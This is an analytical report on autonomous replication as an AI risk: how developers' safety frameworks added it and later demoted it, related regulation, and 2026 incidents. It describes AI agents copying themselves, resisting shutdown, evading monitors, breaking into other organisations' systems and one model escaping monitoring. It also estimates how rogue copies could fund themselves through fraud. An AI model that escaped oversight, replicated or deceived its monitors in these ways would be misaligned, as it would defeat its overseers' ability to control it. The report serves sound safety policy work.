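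Hjalmar Wijk, who had drafted the detailed threshold for ARA the year before, defended a modest form of the first claim. He argued that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. His reasons were that suitable processors are spread around the world, few people keep track of them, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate every member of an insurgency or a hacking network. Another commenter said they had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. Wijk did not claim that such agents could take over, or that they would obtain even 5% of the world's AI processors.

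Other replies concerned money. One commenter predicted that ordinary companies would use the same AI to sell the same services, and would compete until the price fell to the cost of the computing. A self-supporting agent would then have no money to pay for copies. The agents on iLands that ran out of funds in 2026 fit this prediction, but they are poor evidence for it because nobody knows how capable they were. Another commenter pointed out that the objection is much weaker against an agent that steals its computing power.

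Greenblatt thought rogue agents would matter most if governments tried to slow AI development, because the agents, unlike companies, would not obey. He guessed that fairly powerful rogue agents might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on a pause could easily hold back rogue agents too. He compared the concern to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something worse than nuclear weapons.

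This disagreement is partly about how people would behave, and one participant doubted that people would act together at all. The participant knew of no law against an autonomous AI's existence, and removing such agents everywhere would require dozens of countries to cooperate. The participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at about 60%.

Segerie conceded that some of his wording had been too strong, but he still thought "point of no return" was a fair description because the agents might be so hard to stop. He also accepted that natural selection is slower than deliberate design. He now expected people to do much of the work of improving the agents, as open-source developers found ways to run models on cheaper hardware. This is more plausible than selection alone, given how little Barricelli's numbers evolved, but it makes the outcome depend on choices that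 people could change.

Wijk's claim holds up best because it requires only that some copies survive. Segerie's conclusion also requires the survivors to gain on everyone trying to remove them. That depends on how well the rest of the world defends itself, a question that came up again when the debate resumed on LessWrong in 2026. One contributor forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models, because the owners of that computing power lose money when others misuse it and have the best models to defend it. The forecast excluded a world where companies could not deploy those models. A security specialist replied with an estimate that at least two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, but acknowledged that customers tend to call when a break-in is already under way.

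The two estimates are compatible, because the first is about AI data centres and the second is about ordinary company networks. Rogue agents might be shut out of nearly all the hardware that can run a strong model but still find plenty of machines that can run a weak one.

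## How autonomous replication entered developers' risk categories and was later demoted

By mid-2024, when Richard Ngo complained that people were treating a benchmark as a threat, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all included autonomous replication in their safety policies. Within a year, all three had removed it or given it less weight. Under each policy, the developer names capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and promises stronger protection, or a halt, if a model reaches one. A replication test result can therefore delay a product only if replication is one of the thresholds.

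### Three thresholds of different heights

Anthropic was the first developer to include autonomous replication in its risk categories, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023. The policy grades models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, or by showing "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks. A model at this level would need stronger security and stricter deployment rules, and Anthropic committed to pausing training if it could not provide them in time.

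OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction, and "model autonomy", which included replication. OpenAI gave two reasons for tracking autonomy. People could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts to changes and evades attempts to shut it down. A model also needs autonomy before it can exfiltrate itself, improve itself or acquire resources.

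Each risk had four levels. For model autonomy they were as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | Deploy it |
| Medium | Carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as a cloud server or the fee for a freelance job; or complete well-specified coding tasks on a small project | Deploy it |
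| High | Complete open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit; or exfiltrate itself past current security; or do AI research with full autonomy | Neither |

OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safety measures. The first score guided its security work, and the second determined what it could do with the model. A model reached the Critical level if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", by which OpenAI meant instruction that doesn't list explicit approaches. OpenAI expected such a model to be very hard to control and thought it might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down.

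The scale's High level covered only machine-learning work and included no replication ability. Renting a server was a Medium ability, and replicating at a profit was a Critical one. A model that could copy itself to a rented server but not earn enough to pay for it would presumably have been rated Medium, and OpenAI could have released it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 17 May 2024 also included an autonomy level, which a model reached if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". If early-warning tests suggested that a model was close to this level, DeepMind would draw up a response plan.

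These thresholds differ a good deal in how much they require, though they sound alike. Anthropic's was the lowest, because early signs were enough to trigger stronger protection. OpenAI's was the highest and triggered a halt. DeepMind's was in between, because it required an agent to pay for its copies but didn't mention profit. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in some of Palisade Research's runs, which might have counted as early signs under Anthropic's threshold. It had not earned or rented anything, so it would not have met the other two.

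### The changes of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic was also the first to change course. Version 2.0 of its policy, published on 15 October 2024, replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities in general. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software-engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this level of ability as a step towards AI research ability and other abilities that might deserve similar attention, including replication. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not automatically raise the safety level. The same version added a threshold for AI research and development. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, does not include replication among its ASL-3 thresholds.

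In the second version of its framework, published on 4 February 2025, DeepMind dropped its autonomy level, which concerned whether a model could support itself outside the company. It kept the level for machine-learning research. To address whether people could still oversee models inside the company, it added a section on deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. This section sets levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without extra monitoring DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

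The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with High and Critical thresholds. "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became research categories, a new, lower tier that also included sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

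OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain the resources it needs to continue and grow, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether or not someone instructed the model to do this, but only if the model does it without using abilities that belong to a tracked category.

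That last condition narrows the definition considerably. OpenAI can count the danger under cybersecurity if a rogue agent spreads by expert hacking, or under self-improvement if the agent trains a better successor. This leaves the replication category with agents that support themselves by fraud, blackmail and similar crimes that need no special technical skill. Self-exfiltration, which was listed with replication at the Critical level in 2023, doesn't appear by name in any of the new categories.

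### What a research category changes

If a new model could take over the joinery firm's bookkeeping agent, pay its own server rent from freelance work and set up further copies that did the same, it would score Critical for autonomy under OpenAI's 2023 framework. OpenAI could not release it or continue developing it until safety measures had lowered that score.

Under the 2025 framework, the same finding would not by itself hold up the release. For a research category, OpenAI commits to developing its account of how the harm could happen, improving the tests, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews risks and advises the company's leaders, periodically looks at the latest research and considers whether to recommend changes.

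A tracked category requires much more, starting with tests of every covered model before deployment. OpenAI tries to measure the most an adversary could get out of the model by using the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The model cards for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the first models launched under the new version, report that the Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any of the three tracked categories. The group had no replication threshold to judge them against because replication was no longer a tracked category.

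OpenAI also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. But the 2025 framework has no threshold for autonomous replication, so a finding that OpenAI cannot rule out a model's ability to replicate would not trigger anything under it.

Replication can still affect a release after the demotion. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI can argue in the report that the model lacks the ability to carry out tasks autonomously, but it could hardly argue this about a model that had replicated in tests. It would then have to rely on other protections, such as monitoring or restricted permissions. But this requirement applies only if the model has a dangerous ability in some other area. For replication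 itself, the framework lists only one possible response, converting it into a tracked category, and doesn't specify what result would prompt that.

Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, is the best example of what a tracked category does. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and significant work on the model stopped until it could move to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated it the first model at that level and required stronger safeguards. A replication test result could not have triggered these measures without a change to the framework.

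### OpenAI's five criteria

The 2025 framework sets five criteria for tracking a capability, all of which the risk must meet. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How replication fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | A path exists on paper, through crime by many copies, but several steps are uncertain |
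| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Tests exist for many of the parts, but none for a growing population under attack |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in which the harm is severe | OpenAI's definition of replication already includes severe harm |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about, at that scale or cost or with that threat actor, using the tools of 2021 | Probably met: fraud is old, but a self-supporting fraudster with no human operator is not |
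| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Disputed: surviving copies may be hard to remove, but their harm would probably build up slowly |

OpenAI never specified which criterion replication failed. It wrote that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature", though they justified more research and could qualify in future. The framework makes some capabilities research categories because they need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they do no direct harm but might weaken the safeguards against something else. OpenAI's definition of replication includes direct harm, so the need for research is the better fit. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also describes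 tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations.

Replication therefore most likely failed the "measurable" criterion, and next most likely the "plausible" one, because it is hard to design a test for a harm before working out how it would happen. OpenAI said it chose to track self-improvement because it was a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, and added that the evaluations for it were distinct.

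An invented calculation shows why the path to severe harm is uncertain. Suppose each copy of a rogue agent steals $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, and that "hundreds of billions" begins at $200 billion. The number of copies needed to do this much damage in a year is

$200,000,000,000 ÷ $120,000 ≈ 1.7 million.

The hardware would cost $73 billion to $117 billion at the rents Palisade paid to run its larger model, so the crime would be profitable. But the copies would occupy more than three million H100 processors, which cloud companies would have to rent out for a year without noticing, and victims would have to keep falling for the fraud. The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions. Smaller models need less hardware but may steal less, and a population that took several years to reach this size would give people more time to respond. The threat model is still fairly immature, because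 an assessor could make the harm look likely or nearly impossible by choosing different figures, and nobody has good evidence for any of them.

The last criterion depends partly on whether people could remove every copy of a rogue agent, which Segerie, Ngo and Wijk debated in 2024. But OpenAI asks whether the *harm* is inevitable, and a few hundred copies surviving on the fringes of the internet, as Ngo imagined, might do no more harm than ordinary criminals. Replication meets this criterion only if the surviving copies can also multiply faster than people remove them.

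### Were the reasons good?

The best documented reason for the demotion is that autonomous replication is hard to measure, and this reason is partly convincing. The 2023 Critical level referred to survival "in the wild", and a developer can't responsibly release an agent to find out whether it survives. Wijk had needed four simplifying assumptions to make his threshold testable. Individual skills are much easier to score, but an agent's success at each of them doesn't establish what a population of agents would do.

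Yet the framework doesn't require a test of the whole harm for other risks. For example, OpenAI doesn't release a pathogen to test whether a model could help make one. It relies on automated evaluations of "proxies", results that roughly indicate whether a model has crossed a threshold, and follows up with more expensive investigations where needed. RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute released in the same year as the new framework, could have served as a proxy for autonomous replication, with a longer exercise on an isolated network as the follow-up.

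Self-improvement is also hard to measure. OpenAI's High threshold for it is an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The Critical threshold includes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI can estimate these from its own staff and projects, so it has better data on them than on rogue agents. It still has to make a judgement, which it was willing to do because it considered the risk important enough.

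Replication may have been demoted partly because it overlaps with AI research ability, though this is an inference from the documents. Anthropic's checkpoint is meant to warn of both. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, either replication or fully autonomous AI research could place a model at the Critical level. If a model that can do AI research can almost certainly also run a server and earn money, a research threshold might catch dangerous models without a separate test for replication.

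The evidence since then supports this for full autonomous replication and adaptation, but not for copying. Some fairly small open-weight models copied themselves in Palisade's simplified network, although they clearly could not do an AI researcher's work. To earn enough to keep running as conditions change, a model needs a wider range of abilities, and one that has them may well be close to the research threshold. A developer that tests only for research ability would therefore miss the first signs of self-copying, though perhaps not the more dangerous full replication and adaptation. Research and replication also need different protections, because a supervised research model requires checks on what it builds, while a replicating agent requires defences at banks, cloud hosts and other companies unfamiliar with the model.

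DeepMind's change suggests a third reason, that sabotage inside a developer is the more immediate danger. A model that works on its developer's own code, security and experiments already has the computing power that a rogue agent outside would have to rent or steal, and it doesn't need to find customers. METR's 2026 finding that agents at leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is consistent with this view, as are that summer's incidents, in which agents broke into other organisations' systems but didn't set up independent copies. However, an agent that has compromised its developer could use its access to send out copies, so a measure against sabotage may also be the first defence against replication.

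These reasons justify giving replication less attention than self-improvement, but not clearly having no threshold for it. OpenAI could have kept a High threshold for replication with modest requirements, such as better protection for the weights, and reserved the halt in development for the tracked risks it understood better.

Competitors' releases might have weakened the requirements attached to such a threshold before they had much effect. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in a tracked category if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and once open-weight models can replicate, a closed model with the same ability adds less danger. Even then, tracking would have required OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

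### The critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to several of the 2025 changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he rejects OpenAI's case for removing persuasion from the framework, which was that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. He accepts that society may have to respond, but writes that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the company's argument, and reports getting a recommendation to restore persuasion as at least a research category.

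The argument also partly applies to replication. Banks, cloud hosts and the police would do much to stop a population of rogue agents, but only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. Keeping replication as a research category leaves OpenAI with some responsibility for that testing. OpenAI demoted persuasion further, dropping even its commitment to keep developing tests for it within the framework.

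Mowshowitz also defends the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had played no operational part in its work. He grants that every model would be at least Low and that everyone agreed OpenAI could release Medium ones. But he argues that the levels helped people think about how capable a model was, on a scale from a model that posed no danger to one that nobody should train further.

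This loss matters more for replication, whose research category has no levels, than for the tracked categories, which still have two. Despite its gaps, the 2023 scale recorded an agent's ability to rent a server or complete a paid job as a stage toward something worse. Now an outsider comparing two successive OpenAI models can't tell from the framework's ratings whether the newer one is closer to supporting itself.

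Supporters of the demotion can argue that staff will start to ignore a "Medium" rating if they see it on every release and it never leads to action. But Anthropic kept an intermediate measure in 2024, a checkpoint that avoided this problem by requiring more tests and faster preparation when a model reached it.

Developers demoted replication without ruling it out. In an October 2026 study, eight months after version 3.0 of its policy took effect without a replication trigger, Anthropic warned that small models might soon spread across household devices. This is good evidence that Anthropic still takes the risk seriously. The study also suggests a limit of developers' thresholds, because the models it expected to spread were small open-weight ones, mostly from other companies. Even a strict replication threshold at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind would not have applied to them.

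### Red lines and summit statements

While developers were writing their frameworks, scientists and governments were also addressing replication in their own documents. On 10 and 11 March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese experts. Their statement proposed five red lines for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

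The Beijing wording concerns what a system is able to do, so a model could violate it without copying itself. It also sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI did in 2023, because it doesn't mention profit or survival. Taken literally, it would have prohibited several of the models in Palisade's experiment, unless the researchers' instruction that the models copy themselves counted as human approval and the deliberately weak network counted as assistance.

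Two months later, on 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement at an international AI summit. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, and gave as one example "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". METR had introduced that term less than a year before. The ministers treated replication as a way of escaping oversight, whereas OpenAI's later definition emphasises the crimes an agent might commit.

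Neither document could bind a developer. Enforcing a red line requires someone to check whether a model has crossed it and someone to impose a consequence, and the Beijing statement only recommended that governments and developers set this up. The ministers in Seoul agreed to work with companies on thresholds, which left most of the detail to the companies' own frameworks. By 11 months after the summit, none of the three developers had a threshold that replication alone could trigger.

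### Loss of control in law

Later rules mostly replaced replication with a broader term, loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks, including loss of control. The code lists self-replication as one possible source of this risk, along with self-improvement, deception, power-seeking behaviour and others.

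California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does not name replication. It defines catastrophic risk partly by a model's conduct, such as evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The incident must also contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A rogue agent that supported itself by blackmail could meet this definition without copying itself.

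SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks and to follow it. Developers still write their own commitments, and the law doesn't set a replication threshold for companies that never had one or have dropped it.

OpenAI responded to both sets of rules in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026. The framework uses the European code's definition of loss of control and adds the crimes from the Californian law. Its list of possible causes resembles the European code's and includes misalignment, model deception and self-improvement (which appears twice), but not self-replication.

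The ability itself reappears under another description. OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow tests that heavily prompt it to.
- At Tier 2, its impact is broadly that of an expert human on long, complex work, and it can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring.
- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out its evading control.

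One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to Wijk's 2023 threshold, including the resistance to opposition that he found hard to test. But Wijk didn't require an agent to outperform the best human experts, and neither did OpenAI when it rated profitable replication Critical. A model of ordinary competence that could pay for its own copies would have been Critical in 2023, but under the 2026 tiers it might not get beyond Tier 1 unless it was also good at evading monitors.

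OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. They could still affect a release, because the company has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk, including the risk of loss of control, exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it. The law has thus indirectly restored a possible influence of replication on releases that the Preparedness Framework had removed, though OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

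The lower legal threshold for harm also makes the risk easier to take seriously. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. If each copy stole $120,000 a year, an invented figure, about 8,300 copies would steal $1 billion in a year, instead of the 1.7 million copies needed to reach the higher threshold. A population of 8,300 is much easier to imagine, though a court might not count a year of separate frauds as one incident.

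### After the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a good opportunity to reconsider in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and when Astra seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that the company considered its framework, most of it from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI was a little more cautious in its own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment, but didn't name any category it would add or restore.

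OpenAI described changes to monitoring, alignment and security. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The detectors pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If there is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

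These rules depend on a model's general capabilities and tools, not on which dangerous abilities it has shown in tests. They would apply to an agent that tried to copy itself during training, even though replication isn't a tracked category. They would not help much once a copy was running on someone else's hardware, for the reasons behind the original threshold argument.

The Hugging Face incident is a fairly weak argument for restoring the category. The agents did not take their weights with them or try to support themselves, so a replication threshold might not have flagged the models involved. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed the lack of monitoring on the model that escaped to the company's underestimating what it could do. A replication threshold depends on the same kind of estimate. But the incident does undermine one reason for demoting replication,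 the assumption that a developer can put off work on an immature threat model and still have time to develop it.

OpenAI does not appear to have restored the category by the end of November 2026. When it designated Astra in September, it still applied the existing framework's cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices.

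OpenAI's *Safety* page lists its safety publications from 7 October to 9 November. They include a revised statement of how its models should behave, an explanation of how it detects misalignment and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

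Developers might consider replication again when they write safety cases, even if it has no category of its own. To argue that a training run is safe, a developer has to consider how the model could get out and what it could do afterwards, and an honest argument would have to address whether the model could sustain itself. But the developer chooses which risks a safety case covers, and outsiders can more easily notice an omission from a short list of tracked categories.

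OpenAI's latest proposal moves further from lists of particular abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Their first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They suggested basing common benchmarks on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. Under this rule, a developer would hold back a model it could not monitor, whether or not the model could copy itself.
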